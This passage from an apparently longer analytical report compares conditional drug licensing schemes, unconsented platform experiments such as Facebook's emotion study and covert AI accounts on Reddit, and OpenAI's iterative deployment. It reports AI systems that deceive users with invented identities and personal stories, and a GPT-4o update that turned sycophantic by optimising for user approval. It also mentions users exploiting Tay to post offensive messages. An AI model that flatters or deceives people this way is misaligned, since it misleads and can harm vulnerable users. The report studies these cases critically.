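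An expiry date can greatly change a company's incentives. In the earlier example, a company could expect to earn $200 million in the year after the due date if it finished its confirmatory trial a year late, and $150 million if it finished on time. If the licence expires on the due date, a company that finishes late earns nothing that year. If the regulator might grant an extension, delay is more profitable only when the company thinks its chance of getting one is above 75%. An expiry date therefore does little to discourage delay if companies have learned to expect extensions.

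### Europe's one-year licences

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) set out the EU's scheme, which covers drugs for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, for rare diseases and for public health emergencies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and that the company will probably be able to supply the missing clinical data. The drug must also meet an unmet need, meaning that no satisfactory treatment exists or that the drug would be a major advance. The benefit to public health of having the drug now must outweigh the risk of not having all the data.

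Under these conditions, the case for release depends mainly on present benefit, although the evidence for that benefit is incomplete. The committee must also consider, before anyone takes the drug, whether the promised learning is likely to happen. If nobody could ever assemble complete data, the company must apply by a separate route.

The licence lasts one year and comes with "specific obligations" to finish or start certain studies by stated dates, which EMA publishes. The package leaflet must tell patients that the authorisation is conditional, though the survey of cancer survivors described earlier suggests that many will not understand what that means. The company applies for renewal, with a progress report, at least six months before the licence expires. The committee then has 90 days to give an opinion. Once the company has met its obligations, the committee can recommend a standard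 authorisation.

A licence expires automatically only if the company fails to apply for renewal on time. If the company does apply on time, the licence stays valid until the Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The stated reason is that drugs should leave the market only for the sake of public health. This is fair to patients, who should not lose a drug because officials are slow. The regulation also sets no maximum number of renewals, and the committee can change the obligations or their deadlines each time.

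### Translarna's ten years

Translarna (ataluren) is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the muscle-wasting disease that Sarepta's drugs also target. It is meant for patients who can still walk and have a particular kind of mutation. The EU granted it a conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014, according to EMA's *Translarna*. The authorisation required its maker, PTC Therapeutics, to do more research to show that the drug worked.

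In 2023 EMA's committee concluded that the licence should not be renewed. PTC appealed, but the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024. The Commission declined to adopt the opinion and sent it back, as Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation* reports, so that the committee would consider all the evidence, including patient registries and data from everyday use. The committee repeated its negative opinion in June and October, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*. On 28 March 2025 the Commission refused to renew the licence because the drug's effectiveness had not been confirmed.

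By then, Translarna had been on the EU market for ten years and eight months, under a licence that lasted only a year at a time. PTC had been able to keep selling the drug for more than 14 months after the committee's first negative opinion, at least twice as long as the FDA took to withdraw Pepaxto.

The Commission had some reason to hesitate. Failing to confirm that a drug works doesn't prove that it is ineffective, and boys with Duchenne cannot recover the muscle they lose while officials deliberate. But registries, like the outside comparison for Ocaliva, may compare patients who differ in ways other than their treatment, and the Commission was turning to this weaker evidence late, after nine years of conditional sales.

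The refusal did not end access everywhere, and countries reached different outcomes on the same evidence. PTC Therapeutics (2025) said the Commission had indicated that individual countries could use exceptions in EU law to let patients continue treatment. According to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025), France decided in June 2025 to stop paying for the drug, and it is no longer available there. Britain left EMA's system after Brexit, and its health service still offered the drug in April 2025, according to Muscular Dystrophy UK's *Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, remains available in the UK* (2025).

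Translarna may not be typical. A company whose trials succeed has nothing to dispute, so its drug attracts little attention when it converts.

### Japan's regenerative medicines

Japan's scheme began in 2014 and applies only to regenerative medical products, such as cell and gene therapies. A company can start selling a product without a confirmatory trial if the evidence allows regulators to presume that it works. The licence lasts up to seven years. The company must apply again within that time, and regulators then reassess the product's safety and efficacy.

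The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2025) explains how this works. The company must, in principle, track every patient who receives the product. The ministry can extend the term by up to three years. As in Europe, the approval continues beyond its term while officials consider the new application.

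Japan also has a rule that would have helped the patients who took Aduhelm. If a company reapplies and then withdraws its application, the regulator still reviews the data the company collected and publishes a report. The ministry says publishing the results is extremely important because patients received the product before its efficacy had been sufficiently demonstrated.

The first two products to reach the end of the process failed. HeartSheet, made by Terumo, was a sheet of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure. Terumo applied for full approval in September 2023, and the following July a government council found that the product's efficacy had not been shown. By then almost a decade had passed since the conditional approval, according to Citeline's *HeartSheet's Challenges And Withdrawal Hurt Japan's Cell Therapy Hopes*. The council added that the original approval had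 not necessarily been wrong. That is right in principle, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly, but it does not explain why it took so long to reach a finding.

Collategene, a gene therapy from the company AnGes for ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in March 2019. Data from patients treated after approval did not reproduce the results of the earlier trials. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval, and the licence lapsed in June 2024.

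The third product, Nipro's Stemirac, succeeded. It consists of stem cells from the patient's own bone marrow, which doctors infuse after a spinal cord injury. The Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the evidence behind its approval in December 2018. In a trial at a single hospital, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard scale of impairment. The trial had no comparison group, and some patients recover partly without such treatment, so it could not show how much of the improvement was due to the cells.

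After approval, Nipro compared 27 treated patients who had the most severe injuries with 54 patients from outside the programme, and 63 treated patients who had less severe injuries with 125 from outside. The smaller comparison could reliably detect only a large effect. If 20% of the outside patients improved enough to count, about 50% of the treated patients would have to do so to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Public insurance covered the product at about ¥15 million a dose in 2019, so the public paid for much of the learning. At that price, one dose for each of the 90 treated patients would cost about ¥1.35 billion.

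Nipro applied for full approval in November 2025, six weeks before its seven years ran out. A ministry panel met in private on 15 October 2026 and backed the application. Three days later, neither the ministry nor Nipro had published the results of the comparisons. By 17 November, Pharma Japan was reporting full approval for Stemirac, the first product to complete the process. Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* covers the earlier refusal. The deadline made Nipro collect and submit evidence, but the study had no random assignment, which leaves room for doubt about how strong that evidence is.

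Japan has kept granting conditional approvals. In May 2025 it conditionally approved Sarepta's Elevidys, but only for boys aged three to seven who can walk. In March 2026 the ministry approved ReHeart, a heart-muscle sheet, and Amchepry, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Science Japan's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026) calls them the world's first approved treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists produce by reprogramming ordinary cells. Five products were still under evaluation that month, with terms ending between 2028 and 2032.

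Japan's health insurance council has responded to the failures by looking at what these products cost. Ebisawa (2024) reported in *Chuikyo Urges Rethink of Health Coverage for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines* that council members called for rethinking coverage after HeartSheet and Collategene left the market. In November 2025 the council backed halving the profit component in the price formula for conditionally approved products, and new pricing rules followed in January, starting with Elevidys. An industry group warned that the change could discourage research.

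Lower prices during the conditional period could make a company hurry even without an expiry date. If the company in the example earned only $100 million a year until its trial succeeded, finishing a year late would cost it an expected $50 million. Japan's change is much smaller, but it also gives companies a reason to hurry, and it doesn't take the product away from patients.

### Five years for animal drugs

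The strictest scheme covers animal drugs. Since 2004 the FDA has been able to approve some of them conditionally, at first only those for rare conditions or less common species. In 2018 Congress added drugs for serious conditions or unmet needs in common species, such as dogs, if the drugs would be difficult to study. The company must meet the full safety standard but needs to show only a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. The approval lasts one year, and the FDA can renew it up to four times if the company is making progress. After five years the company must have full approval or stop selling the drug.

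GAO's *Animal Drugs* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists all 15 drugs that the FDA conditionally approved between the 2004 law and September 2025. By the end of January 2026, five had full approval, makers had withdrawn two, one had lost its approval through expiry and seven were still pending. The approval that expired was for Kinavet, a drug for tumours in dogs. It ended in 2017 after five years, and the FDA did not have to show that the drug was ineffective.

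Some makers finished just before their deadlines. KBroVet, an epilepsy drug for dogs, won full approval five days before its limit, and Laverdia, for canine lymphoma, won it 24 days before. This looks like the effect of a deadline. But among human drugs whose accelerated approval converted to full approval, the median conversion took only 3.2 years without a deadline, so deadlines may not be the main influence on how fast companies work.

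Seven of the eight drug makers GAO interviewed thought five years was too short. Makers must submit their final reports 180 days before the five years end, which leaves little more than four years for research, and some diseases progress slowly. Veterinarians also objected that when a drug loses its approval, pharmacies that mix their own medicines may sell unapproved versions, so animals may keep receiving the drug with less assurance of its quality. GAO recommended that Congress consider a longer limit.

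The US has no firm limit on how long an animal vaccine can stay conditionally licensed. The Department of Agriculture grants these licences on a similar "reasonable expectation" of efficacy, with annual renewals. Its officials told GAO that in special circumstances they may let a company hold one indefinitely.

### Extending the scheme to people

*Conditional Approval for Human Drugs*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues for giving people the same option, because selling a drug up to five years earlier would make more drugs worth developing and because people, unlike animals, have a right to make their own choices. It also argues that if we care more about people, we should be willing to risk more to save them, in response to the objection that human lives are too valuable to risk in this way. The post supports the Promising Pathway Act, a bill that would create a "provisional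 approval" for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

The post begins by saying that the FDA had conditionally approved a drug for extending dogs' lives, but no such drug is on GAO's list. The argument doesn't depend on this example, but GAO's findings also weaken the claim about incentives. Many of the needs Congress hoped to meet in 2004, such as drugs for parasites in sheep and goats, remain unmet. Human drugs have larger markets, so early sales might do more to encourage their development.

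A more serious objection is that a reasonable expectation that a drug works can rest on much less evidence than accelerated approval requires. Drugs for people with serious diseases can already get accelerated approval. The maker of Felycin, a heart drug for cats, relied on a pilot study in cats and published studies of mice and human transplant patients. FDA officials told GAO that without conventional trials they are less certain that a drug works and know less about its side effects. Patients cannot make much use of a right to choose a drug if nobody can tell them how likely it is to help or harm them.

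Withdrawing the drug would probably be harder too. Families protested when Sarepta had to stop shipping Elevidys, and a regulator that let a provisional approval lapse would face similar pressure, even if the law supported its decision.

### How firm a deadline should be

The schemes differ most in how long a company can go on selling without full approval.

| Scheme | Initial term | Longest time on sale without full approval |
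|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Until the FDA withdraws it | No fixed limit |
| EU conditional authorisation | 1 year | No fixed limit |
| Japan, regenerative products | Up to 7 years | 10 years, plus any pending review |
| US animal drugs | 1 year | 5 years |

Expiry worked most reliably where nobody could extend the licence. In Europe the company had to apply for renewal each year, but the regulators still had to be willing to refuse, much as the FDA has to be willing to withdraw a drug. Japan's regulators took only ten months to refuse HeartSheet once Terumo applied, and most of the delay came from the long licence term they had allowed.

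A firm limit can remove a useful drug just because its trial is slow. In the earlier example, patients' access to prescriptions lengthened recruitment from 20 months to 80, so a five-year limit would pass before the trial had enrolled everyone. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring companies to enrol most of the trial's patients before sales begin. When a licence expires, they could also bar new patients from starting the drug but let existing patients continue. The company would lose most of its future sales, but nobody would be forced to stop a treatment they believe is helping.

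## Experiments on platform users without consent: Facebook and Reddit

Online platforms can change what millions of people see without asking anyone, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a drug, even under a conditional licence. Platforms often make these changes through A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2018). Most attract no attention, but one experiment by Facebook and another by academics on Reddit caused an outcry.

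### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts would change. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments, one on posts with positive words and one on posts with negative words. Each time a user loaded the News Feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. About 47% of posts contained a positive word, so a user in the positive-word experiment with a 90% chance would have lost about 42% of the feed. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

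Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words, and a slightly higher share of negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These differences were at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on Facebook, where they could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But word counts are a crude measure of mood, and an average over everyone cannot show whether the change was worse for people who were already depressed.

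The paper said that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that all users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they joined. *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (Social Science Space, 2014) notes some doubt about whether the terms allowing research were in effect at the time. Two of the study's authors had worked on it at Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided that it fell outside the university's programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, did not apply to Facebook because it is a private company.

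The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. She defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Alex John London, who later criticised learning from drugs already on sale, was more forgiving. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) quotes him as saying that users could reasonably expect Facebook to change how it ranked posts, so explicit consent was unnecessary. He still thought that Facebook should have sought independent review and that asking for consent would have been better.

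Facebook's experiment also addressed an open question, whether friends' happy posts make people feel worse. Some researchers had suggested that they do, but the experiment's results suggested the opposite. If nobody knew which feed was better for users, Facebook was not knowingly giving anyone the worse one. This is only a partial defence, because patients in a clinical trial must usually consent even when experts disagree about which treatment is better.

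### The A/B illusion

Meyer thinks critics of such experiments often overlook the alternative. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015), she describes an "A/B illusion", in which people are more suspicious of randomly assigning users to one of two versions than of giving everyone one version untested. Meyer and Christopher Chabris point out, in an article excerpted in The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, that Facebook's launch had itself changed how people shared their feelings, with unknown effects on their moods. If neither version is known to be worse, giving each to half the users exposes them to no more expected risk than giving one version to everybody, and it lets the company compare the two.

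Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether people think this way. In 16 studies, 5,873 participants each read about a decision to adopt policy A, adopt policy B or compare them in a randomised experiment, and rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Printing them on badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy did so, although nobody in those scenarios had consented either.

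*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant serves a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30% of customers cannot eat dairy while a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of customers, but assigning desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislike experiments.

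People may also have objected to the experiment in Meyer's self-driving car scenario because they objected to one of the policies it tested. In that scenario, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19.0% to the other and 28.0% to the experiment. If nobody would object to both policies, 30.5% would object to one of them and so have a reason to object to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated both policies, and found that people rated the experiments about the same as their less preferred policy (3.48 against 3.44). They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In one, for example, the hospital director appeared to withhold a potentially life-saving reminder from some patients for no reason.

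*Critical condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six studies in which people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. They found an experiment acceptable if they found every policy it tested acceptable, even when it involved deception or lacked consent. On this view, people may have objected to Facebook's experiment because they would also have objected to Facebook routinely hiding their friends' good news.

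Meyer's group then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) found that the experiment scored below people's less preferred policy in four of five scenarios. The exception was self-driving cars. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment best. The dispute has continued. A later project, discussed by Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reproduced the original effect but mostly failed to find it in altered scenarios.

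Some people therefore seem to object to experiments as such, but how many varies widely from case to case. Even if all of them are being inconsistent, they could become consistent by also demanding consent for untested policies, which Meyer and colleagues accept is often reasonable. Their argument shows that a fair test can be no worse than an untested release, but the release itself may have been unacceptable.

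### Covert AI on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three kinds of comment. Some were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. For others, the researchers used AI to infer the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, and tailored the argument to those traits. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the one to publish.

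The forum prohibited undisclosed automation. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. They used a language model to label the comments and checked samples by hand. About 43% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience, and 65% appealed to personal experience, though the AI that wrote them had no such experiences. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that some accounts posed as rape survivors and therapists.

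Users of the forum wanted to hear opposing arguments, so a good argument from an AI might have been useful to them. But they had not agreed to read invented stories of trauma or to let researchers profile them. The Zurich researchers also deceived users about who they were talking to, which Facebook had not done when it hid real posts from people.

Much of what the study promised to teach was also lost. The researchers' preprint was taken down, and the released data do not show which method produced which comment, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether personal tailoring made the AI more persuasive. Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier randomised trial in which people who debated a personalised language model changed their views more than people who debated humans. A live forum is more realistic than such a trial, but the Zurich team could have learned a good deal from willing participants.

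### When a study becomes a product

US rules and the Belmont Report both define research as work that aims to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Meyer notes that this leaves out work a company does to improve its own product. Facebook's experiment showed that a private company may also fall outside the Common Rule even when it publishes general findings. Whether anyone reviews an experiment can therefore depend on its stated purpose and on who runs it, even if the risk to participants is the same.

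Suppose a more affectionate chatbot would make one user in a thousand seriously dependent on it. A university team testing it on 1,000 people could expect one case of harm, and would normally need a review board's approval and each person's consent. A company could release the same chatbot as an upgrade to 100 million people without such approval or consent, and could expect 100,000 cases.

*A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) describes Microsoft's 2016 release of the chatbot Tay on Twitter as live testing. Microsoft had already run user studies and stress tests, and hoped to learn more from a larger audience. Within 24 hours, people had exploited a weakness to make Tay post offensive messages, and Microsoft removed the chatbot. The release revealed the weakness by exposing members of the public to those messages.

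If only studies need review, a developer has a reason to release a model to everyone instead of running a controlled test. A general release would expose more people, and the developer would learn less from it because it has no comparison group. Review would make more sense if it depended on the risk to users, whatever the company calls the release. A board could not examine every small change, since at Google's 2016 rate it would have had more than 27 experiments a day to consider. A company would therefore need a threshold that sends only the riskier ones to the board.

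### Can terms of service count as consent?

Informed consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness, and terms of service meet all three requirements poorly. Users cannot learn from a clause allowing "research" that a company will hide their friends' happy posts, why it wants to, or what the risks are. Facebook could have told users this without revealing which group they were in. Reddit's terms could not have informed users about the experiment there, because outside researchers were concealing it from both the users and the platform.

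Clicking to accept the terms does not show that a user understood them. Most of the cancer survivors surveyed about conditional approval misunderstood even a short warning, and users are unlikely to better understand a clause buried in a long contract.

Whether acceptance is voluntary depends on what users lose by refusing. Someone who rejected Facebook's terms lost access to friends who organised their lives there. A person choosing among several similar chatbots has more freedom, unless an employer or school has chosen for them. But if every developer reserves the right to experiment, users cannot avoid accepting that term by switching chatbots.

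Terms of service can still give users fair notice of changes they would expect anyway, such as a different button colour or a slightly different ranking of posts. London's defence of Facebook relies on this expectation. That defence would not cover a chatbot that a company had secretly made more manipulative to see how users responded.

### Alternatives to individual consent

Meyer doubts that companies could ask for separate consent to each of their continuous, automated experiments. Companies could still tell users that they run tests, describe the kinds of changes they test and publish the results. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. A developer could tell users the same about two versions of a model. But telling users about a test does little for those who can't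 refuse it, so riskier tests need an opt-out or, better, an opt-in.

In 2016, the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning unless users opted out. Many users objected, and the company quickly promised to read notes for this purpose only if users opted in.

People who opt in give clearer consent, but Gupta and colleagues warn that they may differ from other users. If 5% of users volunteer and a model harms 0.1% of them but 1% of everyone else, the measured rate of harm will be almost ten times too low. Developers can reduce this error by recruiting people similar to those who did not volunteer. They should be especially careful about assuming that enthusiastic early users represent children or people in crisis.

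A community can give permission for an experiment on a shared space, which individual users cannot. The Zurich researchers could have asked r/ChangeMyView's moderators beforehand, and the moderators could have asked the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest community consultation, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonation in such spaces. But a vote would not make every risk acceptable, since a majority could approve an experiment whose harms fall on a few members. It is also unclear who could speak for the users of a general-purpose chatbot, who may have only the product in common.

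Independent reviewers can protect people who do not know enough to protect themselves, provided that the reviewers can reject a study. Facebook set up an internal review panel after the outcry, but an article from the Petrie-Flom Center (2014) questioned whether the panel's members had training in research ethics and whether Facebook's scientists could appeal arbitrary decisions. Academic AI research is not a strong model either. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) found that only about 26% of papers with human participants at two major AI conferences reported independent ethical review, although some authors may have obtained it without saying so.

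Sen and colleagues list four conditions under which US review boards can waive consent: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate. An AI company could apply the same test before exposing users to an experimental model. A minor change to a chatbot's wording might pass, but a change that could make users emotionally dependent would fail the first condition, and the company would have to ask for their consent.

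## OpenAI's policy of learning from release

OpenAI has said for years that it releases AI models partly to learn from the people who use them, whereas Facebook's users did not know that the company was experimenting on them. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and regards it as a way of making AI safer.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that the company cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model, however carefully it tests the model. OpenAI therefore releases models to a gradually growing number of people and runs them on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and respond. It also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can contribute more to decisions about the technology once they have used it.

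OpenAI's later post *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that developers learn from each model how to make the next one safe. This argument depends on AI progressing gradually. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and concludes that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

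Gradual progress would help because each model's mistakes should be only slightly worse than its predecessor's, and lessons from the old model should still apply to the new one. But if the damage a model could do doubled with each release, the tenth model could do 512 times as much damage as the first. Its mistakes might be more than society could absorb, even if they were only twice as bad as the ninth model's.

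It is also uncertain how far the lessons apply to later models. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's new systems will always be so similar to its old ones, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

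In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects some future models to cross thresholds at which existing safeguards stop working. The blogger supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. OpenAI accepts that a model's risks could one day outweigh its benefits. It says it might then limit the model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

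ChatGPT's release also set off a surge of spending on AI across the industry, as thezvi points out. If early releases make competitors move faster, people get more experience with AI but less time to adjust before the next model arrives.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would misuse it. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months and published the full model that November. People did not misuse it in the ways OpenAI had feared.

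In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI cites this episode as an example of "outsized caution", which it connects with its old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the 2019 discussions, disputed this account. Nolan quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. He considered the release of GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He feared that the company was now setting a burden of proof that required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" from critics, and that without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

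The caution may have been right even though the release turned out to be harmless. Once OpenAI had published the full model, anyone could download it, and the company could not recall the copies. In Gans's economic model, a planner who cannot undo a release often has reason to start small even when harm is unlikely. The delay also deprived the public of little, since few people needed a program that wrote unreliable prose.

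Brundage's objection also shows that iterative deployment can mean two policies. A developer can start with a few users and admit more only as evidence of safety comes in, or it can release a model to everyone and fix what goes wrong, in which case critics need evidence to stop it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with. Accelerated drug approval shows that the claim about other industries is overstated, although drug companies need a regulator's permission first and must agree to a confirmatory trial.

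### Acceleration ethics

In *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety*, the philosopher James Brusseau says he thinks OpenAI has been too slow. He compares two programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI initially let only 400 people use DALL-E 2, so that staff could check the pictures for signs of misuse. Stability AI let anyone use Stable Diffusion, without hard restrictions on what they made.

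OpenAI defends early release mainly by its results, including safer models later. Brusseau's "acceleration ethics" instead treats innovation as valuable in itself, much like art, so developers may go ahead until somebody gives them a persuasive reason to stop. It counts uncertainty about a model's effects as a reason to release it, because some of the unforeseen effects may be good. Brusseau thinks developers should respond to problems caused by AI with more AI. Stability AI, for instance, offered $200,000 for the best open-source deepfake detector and left its image model unrestricted. Brusseau also wants rules to emerge from what users do, and ethicists to work alongside engineers instead of policing them from outside.

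The argument from uncertainty is strongest when society can keep the good results and discard the bad ones. Suppose a new tool is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm a year for ten years. If nobody can withdraw it, its expected value is zero. If society can withdraw a harmful tool after one year, it will either gain 100 or lose 10, so the expected value is 45. Stable Diffusion is closer to the tool nobody can withdraw, because people can download the model and run it themselves.

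Acceleration ethics also has little to offer bystanders. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake may never have used an image generator, and the intrinsic value of innovation gives her no reason to accept the harm. Brusseau admits that a prize might not produce a working detector, but calls this an empirical question rather than an ethical one. Releasing the model before anyone knows the answer makes it an ethical question too, because people like her will be harmed if the detectors fail.

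### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

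The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

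OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update only because testers were uneasy about it. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user data over the experts. Interconnects AI, a newsletter by an AI researcher, is more sympathetic. It points out that models often seem odd during development, testers struggle to say exactly what is wrong, and OpenAI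 had perhaps hundreds of other signals to consider.

But the A/B test could not resolve the testers' doubts, because it measured users' approval, much as the new reward signal did. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI was using approval as a surrogate endpoint for benefit to users, and training on approval had made it less reliable.

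A delay would also have done users very little harm, since they would still have had the existing GPT-4o and missed only whatever the new version did better. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so most users had no chance to weigh the risk.

OpenAI acted quickly once the fault was clear. It monitored user feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully in place for about four days. Because OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, it can correct faults quickly, but only if people notice them. Users could see the flattery in individual conversations, but a weekend of feedback would not have revealed a harm that built up over several months.

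OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when its A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models first and to explain the known limitations of each update. Nobody outside the company could enforce these promises. But in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural faults, which suggests that it now takes such problems more seriously.

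### Which lessons needed the public

OpenAI could have learned most of this without exposing hundreds of millions of people. Its staff had been discussing the risk that GPT-4o would be sycophantic for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of its release checks.

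A small test would probably have been enough if it had measured sycophancy. If the update made 5% of conversations clearly sycophantic, for example, a random sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, though reviewers would still have needed to look for sycophancy and recognise it. Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped as long as OpenAI was asking only whether they liked the model.

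OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Laboratory testing could not easily have revealed this, because it depends on what people choose to do with the product. But those people were already using the existing version, so OpenAI could have studied their conversations and tested the new version on similar ones, as Williams and colleagues later did by replaying past chats.

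OpenAI also learned little from four days of wide release about the most serious question, whether sycophancy harms vulnerable people. Neither of its accounts includes an estimate of how many users the update hurt.

### Users in distress

By the summer of 2025, the New York Times had reported on people who became absorbed in delusional beliefs during long conversations with ChatGPT. That reporting prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which examines the April update and OpenAI's failure to catch its problems. Individual stories like these show that a crisis coincided with heavy chatbot use, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

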